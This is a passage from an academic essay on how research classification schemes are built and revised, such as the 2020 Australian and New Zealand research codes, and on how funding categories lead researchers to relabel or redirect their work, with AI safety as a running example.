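6. The volume of publications, which the agencies used sparingly.

This is almost the reverse of literary warrant, which the editors of Dewey and Medical Subject Headings rely on. The designers of the 2008 Australian and New Zealand codes worked more like those editors. According to the Australian Research Council's *Consultation Draft Australian and New Zealand Standard Research Classification Review 2019* (2019), they merged or deleted classes where surveys had found very little activity and split some with a great deal. By 2020, expert opinion had replaced the volume of activity as the main warrant for classes.

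There is a good argument for the change, because survey figures depend on the classes that already exist, and a subject without its own code will look small or not appear at all. Experts can still point out such a subject. But the ranking favours subjects that already have an academy or a council of deans, and those bodies have an interest in their own codes. The Australian Historical Association's *Change to ANZSRC codes*, for example, reports that the review supported most of the association's suggestions. Smaller communities sometimes succeeded too. People who analyse educational data campaigned for a code, and Campus Morning Mail's *Where to file new research* reported that the draft included one.

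### Indigenous studies

The review's largest new class was a division for Indigenous studies. The 2008 edition spread 15 fields for research on Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples over nine divisions, and it scattered Māori and Pacific research in the same way. It also included an alternative list that pooled these fields, but the list was little use in practice because it existed only at the field level, and universities and government agencies mostly collected and reported data by division or group.

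The Australian Research Council's *Consultation Draft Indigenous Research* (2019) gives evidence for changing the classification. About 780 researchers in the council's database claimed expertise in at least one of the 15 fields for Indigenous research, compared with 793 for economics and 636 for law. The council had also awarded 660 grants for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander research in ten years, spread across 63 groups, 49 of which had no field for such research. Publications on Aboriginal health rose from 150 in 2009 to 320 in 2018, but this is weaker evidence because the council did not report how much publications grew overall.

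The agencies considered three main options:

- Turn the existing fields into groups, and leave them in their old divisions.
- Create a new division, with cross-references to other divisions such as health and law.
- Create a new division without cross-references.

Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander experts preferred the second option. The statistical offices ruled it out because the United Nations' principles for statistical classifications require classes to be mutually exclusive. They were worried about double counting. If a university spends $100,000 on a study of Aboriginal health, it can report 60% under Indigenous studies and 40% under health, and the national total is still $100,000. If the same class were in both divisions, the whole amount could be counted twice.

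Some people had also suggested a flag that researchers could attach to any field code to mark a project as Indigenous research. The flag would in effect have been a facet, so the field codes would have stayed mutually exclusive. Most of the feedback was against it. Indigenous experts argued that their research is a domain of knowledge with its own methods, and many said they saw themselves as researchers in that domain first and as political scientists or health researchers second. A flag would presumably have treated the domain as a topic within other people's disciplines.

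The agencies therefore chose the third option. Their draft had 67 groups, 22 each for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander, Māori and Pacific research and one for everything else. Several respondents objected that many groups would contain too little data to analyse, so Indigenous research would stay invisible in practice. The council's figures support this objection, since 660 grants in ten years, spread evenly over 22 groups, come to three per group each year. The final version has 20 groups, with six for each of the three areas, one for wider Indigenous studies and one residual group. Spreading the same grants over six groups would give 11 per group each year.

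The new Indigenous studies division doesn't fit neatly with the official principle that field codes sort research by methodology. Its supporters argued for it on that principle, but when some respondents asked whether non-Indigenous people could use the codes, the agencies had to explain that the codes apply to the subject of the research, not the identity of the researcher. An ordinary clinical trial in an Aboriginal community would then qualify by its subject, although its method belongs to clinical science. The division may still be the right choice, because the older arrangement plainly failed the people who needed the figures. But it shows that a class with a strong enough case can be admitted to a scheme under one principle and applied under another.

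The new division for Indigenous research also changes the figures for other subjects. Estimates for health and education used to include Indigenous research in those fields, so part of any fall in these estimates after 2020 may come from the new division.

### Climate change and nanotechnology

The consultation draft proposed a single group called "climate change studies" in the environmental sciences division. The final version instead has a "climate change science" group in the earth sciences division, alongside atmospheric sciences and oceanography, and a "climate change impacts and adaptation" group in environmental sciences. This follows the principle of sorting by method, since modelling the atmosphere and studying how farms adapt to drought need different training.

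The classification also scatters climate research, as Dewey scatters books on garlic. To get a total for the subject, readers have to add the two groups together, and surveys that report only divisions show neither group. A study of climate law would probably fall under a third heading, environmental and resources law. The list of socio-economic objectives brings some of this work together in one division, but that division also covers environmental policy and natural hazards.

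Nanotechnology kept its group in the review but moved to a different division. In the 2008 edition, the group belonged to a division called "technology". QUT (2019), an Australian university, pointed out in its submission that every other division stood for a broad discipline, while this one held subjects as different as computer hardware and medical biotechnology. The agencies abolished the division and distributed its contents. Nanotechnology went to engineering, and biotechnology to the agricultural, biological, biomedical and environmental sciences.

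The Australian and OECD classifications both put nanotechnology under engineering, but the OECD also puts industrial and environmental biotechnology there. Without a conversion, a project on industrial fermentation counts as biology in Australian figures and as engineering in international ones.

The agencies also avoided the reuse of vacated numbers, which Dewey's critics had complained about. The 2020 field divisions start at 30, so no two-digit code from 2008 has a second meaning.

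### Research that belongs to several fields

The agencies asked how the scheme could better represent interdisciplinary research and found "no viable solution" within the classification. Researchers can give a project several codes or divide it among the codes by percentage, and the agencies judged this adequate in most cases.

A network of interdisciplinary research organisations in the region disputed that the feedback supported this. According to *Analysis of the ANZSRC for Use by the DOAJ* (Alvarez, Brown and colleagues, 2022), a report by students at the University of Ottawa, the network reviewed the public comments on the subject and found that only 24% called the existing system adequate. The network has an interest in the result, and people who are content with a system rarely write in about it, but the agencies were relying on comments from the same consultation.

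Evaluators have sometimes added their own classes. In 2009 the organisers of Excellence in Research for Australia added a multidisciplinary code to the official list and gave it to 3.4% of the journals they covered. The Australian Research Council later added a division for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander research in the first round of its engagement and impact assessment, before the official list had one. Evaluators can make such additions quickly because they don't need agreement from other users of the list, but their figures then no longer match the official statistics.

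In 2021 China added "interdisciplinary studies" as a top-level category in its national catalogue of degree subjects, with integrated circuits and national security as the first two subjects. The category gives such subjects an official place much sooner than a ten-year review cycle could. But its subjects have little in common except that they don't fit elsewhere, so it resembles a residual category. The Australian and New Zealand scheme provides more information, because its percentages show which fields a project combines.

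The three other routes compare as follows.

| System | Who decides | How a new field gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Australia and New Zealand | Statistical and funding agencies, after public consultation | Expert bodies and research communities make a case at the next review |
| OECD | National experts in research statistics | A new second-level field, or a place in "other", with the broad fields unchanged |
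| China's degree catalogue | The government | A place in an existing category or, since 2021, in the interdisciplinary one |

### Whether the codes make a difference to grants and rankings

A grant application can list several field codes to show that the project crosses fields, but the codes don't ensure that reviewers will treat it fairly. In *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016) used these codes to test whether interdisciplinary projects were less likely to be funded. They analysed all 18,476 applications, funded and unfunded, to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme from 2010 to 2014. Every applicant had to choose at least one of 1,238 fields and give each chosen field a percentage.

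Bromham and colleagues borrowed their measure of interdisciplinarity from ecology. Ecologists can rate a nature reserve as more diverse when its species occur in similar numbers and are distantly related. The measure replaces the species with research fields and the evolutionary tree with the tree of classification codes. A project combining biology and art would score higher than one combining biochemistry and genetics, and an even split between fields would score higher than a project with 90% in one field. Scores run from 0, for a single field, to 1.

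Projects with higher interdisciplinarity scores were less likely to be funded. The fitted chance of funding for a project with score *d* is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(1.355 + 0.403*d*)). This gives 20.5% for a project in one field (a score of 0), 17.4% for a score of 0.5 and 14.7% for a score of 1, so the most interdisciplinary projects were more than a quarter less likely to be funded than single-field projects.

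The result held after the researchers allowed for the year, the main field, the number of investigators and the type of university, and it held in nearly all divisions. Mixing a successful field with a less successful one could lower scores simply by averaging, but then applicants from the less successful fields should have gained from mixing, and most of them didn't.

The cause is less clear. Reviewers from one discipline may be unable to judge the rest of the project. Interdisciplinary proposals may also be harder to explain, less focused or, on average, weaker. Bammer, in *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded*, emphasises that reviewers may lack the knowledge to evaluate how a project plans to integrate its parts. Data on success rates can't separate these explanations. The codes themselves may have done no harm, but they made the pattern measurable because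 applicants had already stated the mixture of fields in numbers.

The measure of interdisciplinarity depends on how the classification tree groups fields. A proposal split evenly between nanotechnology and materials engineering spanned two divisions under the 2008 codes but falls within one under the 2020 codes. The same proposal would therefore now score as less interdisciplinary.

The choice of scheme can also change the rankings of institutions and authors. Most databases classify whole journals, and each paper inherits the field of its journal. *Classifications of science and their effects on bibliometric evaluations* (Shu, Ma and colleagues, 2020) compared this method with classifying each paper separately, and found that the choice affected the rankings of the most productive authors more than those of the most productive institutions.

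In a hypothetical case, an author with ten papers in a field loses 30% of her output there if three of them move to other fields. A university with 2,000 papers in the field may lose 300 but gain 280 that had been coded to other fields because of their journals, a net loss of 1%. Field totals for a whole university are therefore fairly reliable despite errors in the codes, but an assessment of one person isn't. In this respect, a small department is probably closer to one person than to a university.

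### The eight works under the 2020 codes

The table below classifies the eight invented works from the first section under the four-digit groups in Griffith University's *ANZSRC 2020 Fields of Research Codes*. Each work is matched by method first, as the scheme requires.

| Work | Closest group | Another plausible group |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Machine learning (4611) | Artificial intelligence (4602) |
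| Debate method | Machine learning (4611) | Human-centred computing (4608) |
| Misuse benchmark | Cybersecurity and privacy (4604) | Artificial intelligence (4602) |
| Shutdown proof | Artificial intelligence (4602) | Economic theory (3803) |
| Data filter | Machine learning (4611) | Data management and data science (4605) |
| Replication | Machine learning (4611) | Artificial intelligence (4602) |
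| Evaluation library | Software engineering (4612) | Machine learning (4611) |
| Harm study | Sociology (4410) | Human-centred computing (4608) |

Every work has a place, including the evaluation library, which had none in the 2025 taxonomy. The library also fits the list of activity types, because experimental development covers producing new tools. None of the four types mentions replication, so the replication is again hard to tell from the probe.

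But the codes don't show that the eight works are related. The works fall into five groups, and four of them are mixed in with other machine learning research. Surveys that report only divisions would count seven works under information and computing sciences and one under human society. Indigenous research was in much the same position before 2020.

None of the 213 groups has AI safety in its name. The closest of the OECD's 42 second-level fields is "computer and information sciences", which doesn't separate AI from the rest of computing.

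AI safety would have a mixed case for its own group under the rules of the 2020 review. It is weak on the most important kind of evidence because no academy or council of deans speaks for it, although a computing society could. It does much better on communities of practice, since it has its own laboratories, institutes and conferences. A low publication count would matter little in the ranking, but it could still make the group useless for statistics. If Australian researchers wrote 3% of the 1,282 safety papers in Silva and Oduro's count for 2025, a national group would receive about 38 papers a year, and a dozen fields within it would average about three each.

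Mutual exclusivity is a bigger obstacle. Research on how to train a model safely uses the same methods as other machine learning, so a group for AI safety would overlap with the existing machine learning group. The agencies might split the field as they did climate change, with one group for technical work under computing and another for policy under human society or law.

An entry in the list of socio-economic objectives would fit better. That list sorts research by its aims, and on the broad conception that Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend, AI safety research shares the aim of reducing harm. One new objective could cover both the shutdown proof and the harm study, whatever their methods. But Australian grant panels and evaluators work with the field codes, and the council uses objectives only for reporting. A new objective would make researchers' work visible in the statistics but would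 probably do little for their grant applications.

The scheme's editions came out in 1998, 2008 and 2020. If the next interval is also ten to twelve years, the next edition will appear between 2030 and 2032. By then, at the Shallow Review's estimated growth rate of 20% a year, the field would be more than twice as large as it was in 2025.

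## Looping effects and performativity

Suppose the next edition of the Australian and New Zealand codes has a group for AI safety, and grants filed under it double within five years. Researchers may have taken up new problems or just described their old ones in new words. Philosophers and sociologists have long studied how classifications change the things classified, though their main examples are patients and financial markets rather than research fields.

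### Kinds that react and kinds that do not

The philosopher Ian Hacking uses the term "looping effect" for cases where a classification changes the people it classifies, and those changes in turn alter the classification. His simplest example is multiple personality, which a few psychiatrists began to diagnose around 1970. According to *Kinds of People* (Hacking, 2007), patients at first had two or three personalities, and within a decade the average was seventeen. The larger numbers became part of the standard symptoms, so therapists looked for more personalities. When psychiatrists later renamed the disorder and stopped expecting a set of distinct personalities, patients stopped having them.

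Hacking insists that names alone do not have this effect. His account has five interacting elements, which would each have a counterpart in a research field: the classification (the map), the people classified (researchers), the institutions (foundations and universities), the knowledge about those people, including mistaken beliefs (the common view of which topics matter), and the experts (reviewers). These roles overlap more than in medicine, because researchers review one another's proposals and often draw the maps.

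*Interactive Kinds* (Khalidi, 2010) splits the loop into two halves. People react to the classification, and then the classifiers revise it. The Shallow Review did something like the second half when it gave evaluations their own section because there were so many of them. But it did not claim that an earlier map had caused the growth in evaluations, so this is not evidence of a complete loop.

Hacking contrasted such "interactive" kinds with "indifferent" ones. A red dwarf star, for example, stays the same whatever astronomers call it. Hacking once held that only kinds of people are interactive, and that this makes them fundamentally different from natural kinds such as copper or tigers. Cooper (2004) argues in *Why Hacking is wrong about human kinds* that feedback doesn't establish this difference.

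Khalidi offers dogs as a counterexample. People judged some wolves to be tamer than others and bred from them, and the animals changed so much that people needed new classes such as "golden retriever". Hacking had answered a similar example, about microbes that adapt to our attempts to kill them, by saying that microbes don't know what we are doing to them. Khalidi replies that the patients in Hacking's own examples did not always know their diagnosis either, and that if awareness is part of the definition, it is trivial that only people (and perhaps some animals) can be interactive.

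By 2007 Hacking no longer thought that interactive kinds form a separate class, although he still thought that classifications and people interact. He also rejected natural kinds, so he thought Cooper was disputing a distinction between two classes that nobody can define clearly. The philosopher Sophie Allen defends a narrower difference in *Kind Behaving Badly*. She argues that people need classifications to act intentionally, which gives a reason to separate human interactive kinds from the rest. Unlike a wolf, for example, a researcher can apply a category to themselves by claiming on a form to work on AI safety.

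The idea that categories affect research fields requires only that research reacts to classification, so it doesn't depend on whether dogs do too. Allen's point helps explain why research can react in two ways, by changing or by appearing to change.

### Degrees of performativity

Performativity is the capacity of a description, model or classification to change what it describes. The word comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who noticed that saying "I bet you sixpence" makes a bet rather than reporting one. Sociologists later applied it to economics, where their best-known case is the Black–Scholes–Merton model, a formula for pricing options, which are contracts that give the right to buy or sell something later at a fixed price. Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo argued that after traders adopted the formula in the 1970s, prices moved towards its predictions.

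MacKenzie's 2006 book distinguishes four degrees of performativity. The table paraphrases the definitions, as quoted in Ortmann's *But what is ‘Performativity of Science’?*, and adds invented examples from a map of AI safety.

| Degree | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | People use the description | A foundation copies the map's headings into its application form |
| Effective | Using it has an effect | Applicants choose a heading, which determines who reviews them |
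| Barnesian, after the sociologist Barry Barnes | Using it makes it truer | Evaluations appear on the map as a major area, money follows, and they become one |
| Counterperformative | Using it makes it less true | A topic appears on the map as neglected, money follows, and it is no longer neglected |

The last row matters for anyone who publishes a list of gaps. Silva and Oduro found only two papers whose main topic was control. If a foundation funded more work on control because of this finding, the finding would then describe the field less accurately.

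The third degree is hard to prove. *Reactivity in the human sciences* (Marchionni, Zahle and Godman 2024) points out that when a model has influenced the evidence, it may be impossible to tell whether it fits because it was accurate or because people acted on it. A map that put evaluations first in 2023 might have been a good forecast of the later growth in evaluations work, a cause of it, or both.

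Ortmann thinks the first two degrees are the same. Traders are part of the market, so if they switch to a new formula, the market has already changed. The same is true of the foundation in the table, because applicants who fill in its form are doing something different.

He proposes three degrees instead. A statement is generically performative if it has any effect on the world, reflexively performative if it becomes more or less accurate by affecting what it refers to, and constitutively performative if it creates what it refers to, as "I resign" does. Declaring that Pluto is not a planet changed nothing about Pluto, so the declaration is only generically performative.

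Applying this typology requires deciding what a description refers to. Ortmann notes that the option formula can be read as a description of real prices or as a rule for what a rational trader would pay under certain assumptions. Traders' behavior could make the description more accurate but could not affect the rule. A map of AI safety is similarly ambiguous, since it may describe what researchers do or what they write in their abstracts.

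### Whether influence deserves the name

Mäki objects in *Performativity* that this wide use of the word confuses constituting an act with causing one. Saying "I bet" in the right circumstances *is* making a bet, whereas publishing a formula only causes traders to behave differently. On this view, a funder's list that leads researchers to change their topics influences them, and calling it performative adds nothing.

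Ortmann replies that Austin himself gave up the sharp division between stating and doing, because stating a fact is also a way of doing something, such as warning or informing. Austin's theory therefore leaves room for using "performativity" for causal effects. This rebuts the charge of misreading Austin, but it doesn't show that the wider use of the word is useful.

In *How Performativity Works Across Disciplines*, Caliskan and three colleagues, including MacKenzie, reviewed 3,532 works with "performativity" in their titles. Caliskan concedes that the term risks becoming a vague slogan, and suggests asking each time it is used whether devices, actors, representations or networks have changed. In a research field, these could be changes to, respectively, an application form, a researcher's choice of topic, the wording of an abstract, and who works with whom.

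Mäki's distinction is worth keeping even if the word "performativity" stays broad, because a funding category involves both relations. When a foundation accepts a project into its safety programme, the decision itself makes the project part of the programme. Whether the team then does different research is a causal question that the decision doesn't settle.

### Performative power

*Performative Power in Science* (van Basshuysen) uses three factors to explain why some descriptions have large effects and others have none. Reach is how many people, and which ones, encounter the description. Acceptance is whether they believe it and act on it. Relevance is whether it concerns something that matters to them. A forecast that a cryptocurrency will soar has no effect if it reaches only people who would never buy one, even if they all believe it.

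These factors suggest that a detailed map can have less effect than a crude one. The 2025 taxonomy from the Berkeley researcher has 31 classes for technical safety work, but it reached only people who came across it online, and no grant depends on it. The Australian codes have no class for AI safety, but every applicant to the Discovery Programme had to choose at least one of them. The codes probably influence an Australian safety researcher more than any map of the field does.

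Unlike forecasts, funding categories can also influence people who don't accept them. A false rumour that a bank is failing causes a run only if customers believe it. Researchers can think a funder's category is badly drawn and still write their proposals to fit it, as long as they believe the funding is available.

Van Basshuysen would measure a description's performative power by how far events depart from what would have happened without it, though he admits that this baseline is difficult to estimate. Suppose a funder had announced a safety category in 2023 and credited it with the growth in safety papers by 2025. The field was already growing before the announcement, so only growth beyond the existing trend could be the category's effect, and perhaps not all of that.

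He worries about such effects when research has power out of proportion to its quality, but doesn't think they are bad in themselves. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that economies tended to shrink when public debt exceeded 90% of national income, and governments cited the finding to justify spending cuts. In 2013 a graduate student and his co-authors found a spreadsheet error and other faults in the paper. By then other economists had published similar results, which probably strengthened the paper's influence.

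A field map could acquire power in the same way if one foundation adopted its headings and others copied them. Each new user would make the headings look better established, even if nobody had checked them. Lock-in could then keep the headings in use after their faults were known. Van Basshuysen's approach would break up that concentration of power, even if doing so produced different or larger effects. This might mean encouraging funders to use several rival maps.

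### From categories to a changed field

The argument that categories change research fields has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Researchers know the categories.
2. Money and jobs depend on the categories.
3. Researchers can change their topic or their wording.
4. So the categories change the field.

Researchers know the headings on an application form and can react to them. They don't know how a later study will label their papers, so the four classes in Silva and Oduro's study could not have influenced the papers it counted. But a classification can change which work gets done even if researchers don't know about it, for example when a foundation sorts proposals privately and rejects whole classes.

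Funding can depend on some categories in a scheme but not on others. Australia's socio-economic objectives, for example, play no part in grant decisions, so researchers have little reason to change anything because of them.

A sceptic could also say that the money, not the category, changes research. Hacking made a similar point about the tuberculosis bacillus: "it is the vaccine that kills, not our words". Khalidi replies that the effects in Hacking's own examples also come from what people do with the words.

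We can test the sceptic's claim by holding the money constant and changing the category. Suppose a foundation has $10 million, enough to pay for every project that qualifies. If it offers the money for interpretability, two of the eight invented works, the probe and the replication, qualify without any change. If it offers the same sum for research on deception, the probe still qualifies, but the replication may not. Any difference comes from the category, since the money is the same.

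The third premise combines two abilities, redescribing research and changing it, and the first is much easier. The researcher who wrote the shutdown proof could describe it as work on loss of control, agent foundations or formal methods in an afternoon. Moving to interview studies would take her years, and she might do them badly. Reviewers limit what she can claim, but when a category is vague they have little to check her claim against.

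So it doesn't follow that the categories change the field's research, because researchers may change only their wording, which affects only the field's records. But if funding depends on a category and some researchers find it worthwhile to change their topics, the category will change some of the research, and the records will probably overstate the change.

### Relabelling and redirection

Relabelling means describing unchanged work in the terms of a favoured category, whereas redirection means changing the work itself. A small model shows how much the two can differ.

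A field has 100 projects, and 20 of them carry a certain label. A funder announces that it favours the label. Fifteen more projects then adopt it without changing their work, and another five adopt it and change their work to fit. The number of labelled projects doubles to 40, but three-quarters of the increase is relabelling.

The relabelled projects may have belonged under the label all along, or they may still not belong there. The next table assumes that the original 20 did belong.

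| | The 15 always belonged | The 15 never belonged |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that really belonged before | 35 | 20 |
| Projects that really belong now | 40 | 25 |
| Real growth | 14% | 25% |
| Error in the old count of 20 | 15 too low | None |
| Error in the new count of 40 | None | 15 too high |

Hacking describes both possibilities in the history of autism. An early survey in London found 4.5 cases per 10,000 children, and by 2007 researchers were citing rates ten times as high. He says this was likely in part because schools and health services had learned to notice the symptoms, which resembles the left-hand column, and because doctors had widened the criteria to an "autistic spectrum", which is closer to the right-hand column.

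In both columns, apparent growth is 100%, far above the real growth. But relabelling has made the records more accurate in one and less accurate in the other, so a funder shouldn't assume that relabelling is dishonest. A team that studied monitoring for years before anyone called it AI safety may be using a term that other people will now search for.

Even the count of five redirected projects may overstate the funder's effect. If two of the teams would have changed topic anyway, the funder caused only three changes. The funder can also alter the field by ending projects. If it later ends ten of the 60 unlabelled projects, the labelled share rises from 40% to 44% (40 of 90), although no remaining project has changed its work or wording.

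Relabelling research can also lead to redirecting it. Between 2003 and 2005, some refugee children in Sweden stopped eating, speaking and moving. As Marchionni and her co-authors recount, Hacking argued that a few had a rare but genuine disorder, and that others first imitated it under family pressure, to improve their chances of asylum, and gradually came to behave that way in earnest. Something similar could happen, in far less desperate circumstances, to a research team that adopts the safety label for money. The team may have to report to a safety officer, attend safety workshops and hire someone with safety experience, and its next project may really be about safety.

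Separating the two effects requires comparing what the same teams did before and after the funder's announcement. Classifying projects by facet would help, because a project has probably been relabelled if its stated problem has changed but its method and object have not. This evidence is not conclusive, since a team can apply the same method to a new problem.

The label's editors might respond by widening its definition to cover the 15 projects that never belonged. The classification would then have changed because researchers reacted to it, which completes Hacking's loop, although the research in 95 of the 100 projects would be the same as at the start.

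## What happens when funders and institutions adopt a classification

Whether researchers change their work or only its description depends partly on how institutions attach money and jobs to a label.

### How a category takes hold

A category can gain a hold on a field in five steps:

1. A funder names the category in a call for proposals.
2. Researchers write proposals to fit it.
3. The funder appoints reviewers and staff for the category, and universities create jobs in it.
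4. Someone counts the projects and papers that belong to it.
5. The funder cites the count to justify the next call.

The chain can break at any step. Researchers may not apply because the topic is too far from what they know, and reviewers may reject proposals that use the category's name without planning work that fits it. Sometimes the money never reaches the people it is meant to influence. *Governing Science* (Gläser and Laudel, 2016), a review of how policy affects research, reports that Australian universities copied the government's performance-based funding formulas in their own budgets, but had so little money that hardly any reached individual researchers. At the fourth step, the count may miss the work, and at the fifth, a new government may want less work in the category.

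An unbroken chain still doesn't prove that research has changed, because some teams would have written the same papers with other money. A board that renews a programme based on an accurate count may therefore overestimate what the programme achieved.

Over time, a label that was first used only for show can begin to matter. Gläser and Laudel describe the "promise-requirement cycle" identified by the science policy scholar Arie Rip, in which scientists make promises to win support and their field is then expected to keep them.

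*Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, is the best-known study of how published measures change behaviour. It examines how US law schools responded to magazine rankings and describes two mechanisms. In a self-fulfilling prophecy, a tiny difference in score becomes a difference in rank, applicants take it for a difference in quality, and the higher-ranked school attracts stronger students. Commensuration turns unlike qualities into one number, so schools with different aims have to compete on the same scale.

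Some schools moved money into scholarships for applicants with high test scores, which was a real change. Some also moved weaker students into part-time courses that the ranking didn't count, which improved the figures without improving the school. Admissions data from 1996 to 2003 support the first mechanism, because a school's rank affected where students applied and whom the school admitted. But a ranking probably has a stronger effect than a funding category, since a school can't withdraw from a ranking, while a researcher can apply for funding elsewhere.

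### What it costs to change a scientist's direction

The strongest evidence on the second step comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. NIH awards grants for topics that scientists choose themselves, but it also runs competitions on narrow topics, such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses data on these competitions to estimate how much money it takes to get scientists to change topics.

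The competitions studied in *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019) each offered roughly $2–3 million. Myers inferred the cost of changing direction from the money on offer, how similar the topic was to each scientist's earlier work, and whether the scientist applied. For example, if scientists were as likely to enter a $2 million competition near their own subject as a $3 million competition further away, the extra distance would deter them as much as an extra $1 million would attract them.

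By this method, a scientist would need to expect roughly $4 million to change direction by 30%, much more than any common type of NIH grant awards. Scientists still often make changes of this size, presumably in many cases for reasons other than one competition's money. An earlier version of the paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that a change of one standard deviation, which Myers called small, would require a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. This implies a starting point of about $330,000 a year.

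Scientists' decisions to apply depended far more on how similar their earlier work was to a competition's topic than on the money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times as much effect on the decision as being at the 80th percentile. Narrow topics with expert reviewers apparently leave little room for relabelling, since scientists who could win just by rewriting their abstracts would hardly be discouraged by the distance between the topic and their earlier work.

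Myers also compared applicants who won grants with applicants who did not. Their proposals were of equal quality, but their chances differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets, so the comparison separates the effect of the grant from the effect of being a better scientist. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the aims of the competition. Both effects faded after four to five years.

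The redirection in these results was temporary, and most of the scientists who applied already worked on related topics. Targeted grants aren't necessarily a mistake, though, because Myers found that attracting more productive scientists may more than offset the extra cost. The $4 million figure doesn't transfer to other fields. A biomedical scientist may have a laboratory with specialised equipment and staff, while a machine learning researcher can often use the same computers for a different question.

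### Nanotechnology and other priority programmes

Broad categories leave more room for relabelling than narrow ones. Gläser and Laudel give nanotechnology as an example of an umbrella term. Such terms help scientists win support for work that nobody can yet describe precisely, and they can make separate work look like a joint effort. The historian Bernadette Bensaude-Vincent studied materials science, nanotechnology and synthetic biology, and found that researchers in all three kept strong ties to their original disciplines.

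The OECD's 2007 revision gave nanotechnology its own place in the official codes, so statistical offices count it as a field. Much of its early growth may have come from chemists, physicists and engineers who described familiar work in a new way, though they could also have taken up new problems without leaving their disciplines. Gläser and Laudel have little doubt that targeted funding leads to more research on the intended topics and to more "window dressing", their term for presenting research so that it appeals to funders. They could not find evidence on how the content of research changes in detail.

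They concluded in 2016 that little was known about how governance affects the content of knowledge. One reason was that scholars of science policy tended to study programmes and count their outputs, while sociologists of science watched researchers at work and paid little attention to programmes. Few studies connected a policy to the work of a laboratory and that work to a whole field.

Many of the studies that did look for effects inferred them from timing. In 1989, for example, Spain began to raise the salaries of academics who published enough articles in international journals, and the number of such articles rose. A later study found a similar rise among researchers whom the scheme didn't cover. In 2004, Norway introduced an indicator that awarded points for publications. The points had risen by 82% by 2012, but research funding had also grown by 37% and research staff by 21%. Even where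 such an indicator has an effect, it may only lead people to publish more papers on the same subjects.

Gläser and Laudel also describe researchers doing new work under an old label. Reviewers favour proposals connected to an applicant's earlier work, so researchers who want to start something new sometimes "bootleg", paying for it from a grant they received for something else. A funder that relied on its grant records would miss this work, just as window dressing would lead it to see new work that wasn't there.

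The effect of a category also depends on what other funding researchers have. In 1996 Loet Leydesdorff and Élaine Gauthier compared priority programmes in Canada and the Netherlands. The Dutch programmes redirected research, because researchers there had more basic funding and could use the programmes to expand the chosen specialties. Canadian researchers needed the money to maintain their existing lines of work, so they mostly relabelled that work. A 2014 study found that Dutch universities no longer had this spare funding, and that fields outside the priorities could disappear as a result.

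Rules about stem cells show that a category restricts research less when researchers can find other funding. In 2001 the US government limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. American research in the area declined until 2003, then recovered because elite universities had other money and researchers collaborated with colleagues abroad. French law restricted all such research, whoever paid for it, and required it to promise significant therapeutic advances. Philippe Brunet and Michel Dubois compared France with the UK and concluded that the French rules reduced the scale of the research and steered it towards particular diseases and away from fundamental questions.

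### Health projects and the papers they produced

Later studies have compared what researchers promise with what they publish. In *How can we measure the evolution of health research?*, Fajardo-Ortiz, Thijs and colleagues (2026) classified more than 26,000 funded projects and their publications on a five-level scale, from basic biomedical science to health policy and management. They compared the European Union's collaborative health programmes since 2008 with European Research Council grants, for which scientists choose the topic, and with three kinds of NIH grant for collaborative research.

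Projects in the EU's collaborative programmes shifted markedly towards diagnosis, whole populations and health systems. European Research Council projects and two types of NIH grant changed less, and basic biomedical research remained dominant in them. Publications from the EU programmes shifted only moderately, and basic research remained central to them.

One explanation is that applicants wrote what the EU wanted and then carried on with much of their earlier research. Another is that a project that tests a treatment on patients may also publish several papers on the cells involved, even if its proposal described the project accurately. Researchers also write proposals for funders and papers for specialists, so the same work can look more applied in the proposal than in the paper.

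Measurement error is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The software's classifications matched those of experts on about 82% of the projects and were up to 95% accurate on the publications. Random errors in classifying projects would tend to hide a shift rather than create one. However, the software could systematically misclassify projects if applicants learned to promise more benefits for patients. The study therefore shows that descriptions changed more than published work did, but not how much of the difference was relabelling.

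### Keyword screening at the NIH

In 2025 US agencies reversed the usual process by naming words they didn't want. Under NIH guidance issued in March, if a project contained language about diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) but did not support DEI activities, staff were to request an updated application or progress report without the language. A federal court annulled the directives in June.

NIH also uses the titles, abstracts, statements of relevance and specific aims of its grants to count its research. Each year its software uses these texts to sort the grants into more than 300 categories, from cancer to minority health. *Still funded, no longer counted* (Xie, Zhang and Wang, 2026) followed continuing projects through the change to see what happened to the categories. Among 5,461 projects whose 2024 summaries contained at least one screened term, 39.7% had lost every such term by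 the following year, compared with 0.08% the year before.

The number of projects counted under minority health changed with the wording of their summaries. Among continuing projects in that category, 99.4% of those whose summaries stayed the same kept it, compared with only 15.7% of the 281 whose summaries no longer named a racial or ethnic group, although all 281 were still funded.

Most of the projects that lost both the name and the category do seem to have been about minority health, so the software was probably not just correcting old mistakes. Xie and colleagues checked a random 50 of these projects, and reviewers who didn't know which projects had lost the category judged that 42 had met its definition in 2024. Names in a summary are also usually informative about who takes part. In new grants with published trial data, the share of Black participants was 60 percentage points higher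 when the title named Black populations than when the summary didn't mention them, though only 2% of new grants had such data.

It is harder to find out whether the research changed. Reviewers compared the old and new summaries of 70 projects whose summaries no longer named a group. In 20 of them, only the wording had changed. In 49, the edit had also changed a stated aim, exposure, outcome or intervention concerning the group. A team that rewrites its aims may go on to do different research, or may only be trying to satisfy its funder.

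Records outside the NIH review's control give a partial answer. By September 2026, 4.5% of the clinical trials linked to projects that had dropped a group's name from their summaries had been stopped, suspended or withdrawn, compared with 2.5% of those linked to projects with unchanged summaries. Rules on who could join a trial stopped naming the group in 7 of 45 cases, compared with 5 of 105 where the summary was unchanged. Both differences could be due to chance, and trials take years to change. The study therefore shows that projects were relabelled in the official record, but not whether the research itself was redirected.

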